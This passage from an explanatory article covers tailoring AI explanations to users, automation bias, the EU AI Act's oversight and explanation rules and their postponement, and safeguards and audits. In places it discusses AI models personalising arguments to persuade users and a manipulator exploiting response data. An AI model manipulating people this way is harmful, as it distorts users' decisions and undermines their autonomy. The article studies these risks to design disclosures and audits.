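Choosing one design by its average result also tends to favour the largest group. In the earlier example, form A was better for group 1 (80% against 70%) and form B was better for group 2 (75% against 60%). If group 1 made up 90% of users instead of half, A would average 78% and B 70.5%, so a company would choose A. Tailoring would then raise the overall average by only 1.5 points, but group 2's accuracy by 15 points. A company that considered only the average might decide that tailoring was not worth the cost.

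This is a strong argument for reporting results for each group. But, as with age in Nimmo's study, a gap between groups does not by itself show that tailoring would help. Sometimes a clearer design for everyone would narrow the gap. In other cases, users can ask for what they need, such as a version that works with a screen reader, without the system profiling them.

Tailoring may also affect the people being judged, because two loan officers who see different explanations might reach different decisions about the same applicant. Loan officers already disagree, and tailoring that made each of them more accurate would reduce mistakes overall. But to explain a refusal properly, a bank would need a record of what the officer saw.

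### What the EU's AI Act requires

For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess loan or job applicants, the AI Act has separate rules for people who oversee the systems and people affected by their use. Under *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Companies must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

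Awareness of being influenced may not be enough to change behaviour. People in the stock experiment felt more influenced by personal arguments but still moved towards the AI's ranking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

*Article 86*, also on the Commission's site, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right could cover a loan applicant, but not the loan officer who saw the AI's advice.

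Neither article calls for tailoring to individual users. Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but does not mention the overseer's personality or ability. One could argue that an explanation is "meaningful" only if its recipient can understand it. That argument would support plain language for lay people, but not a requirement for personality profiles.

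The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply to uses such as lending and recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 was not postponed, but the Commission explained in its December 2025 presentation *AI Omnibus* that the article would have no practical effect until some systems legally counted as high-risk.

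Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that provide or use AI must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Until the July 2026 changes softened this duty, companies had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough.

### Safeguards

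Rahman and colleagues recommend letting users inspect, correct or remove the personal information that a system uses, and see an unpersonalised version of its argument next to the personalised one. Before arguing for anything, the system could also ask users what evidence would change their minds. Many people will not bother to change settings, so the unpersonalised version would probably help most if it appeared automatically for important decisions.

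They also want assistants to disclose which outcome they are arguing for, whose interests it serves, and how personal information changed the argument. A notice that says "personalised for you" is much less specific and may do little. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which people were still persuaded after learning that AI had written or personalised a message. People in their own study noticed the context-based personalisation without being told about it, and it still affected them. The study did not test the fuller disclosure, which might work better.

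Li and Yin recommend protecting records of how people respond to AI and teaching users to interpret explanations. Protecting the records would help with privacy but would not stop a determined manipulator. Li and Yin trained each of their models on data from at most 80 people, whose base pay totalled less than $100 per task, so an outsider could collect similar data cheaply.

When decisions have right answers, measuring accuracy is a stronger safeguard than measuring acceptance. A company could catch charts that made decisions less fair by comparing error rates across groups. It would not catch false charts that made people more accurate, but an auditor with access to the AI could recalculate the weights and compare them with what users saw.

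For choices without a right answer, Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring how far people move from their first decision, as well as what they think of the AI. An auditor could also ask an assistant the same question with several invented user profiles. If the recommendation never changed but the personal arguments for it did, the assistant might be using the profiles only to persuade. Some advice, such as paying off expensive debt first, suits nearly everyone, so the auditor would also need to check who profits when people follow it.
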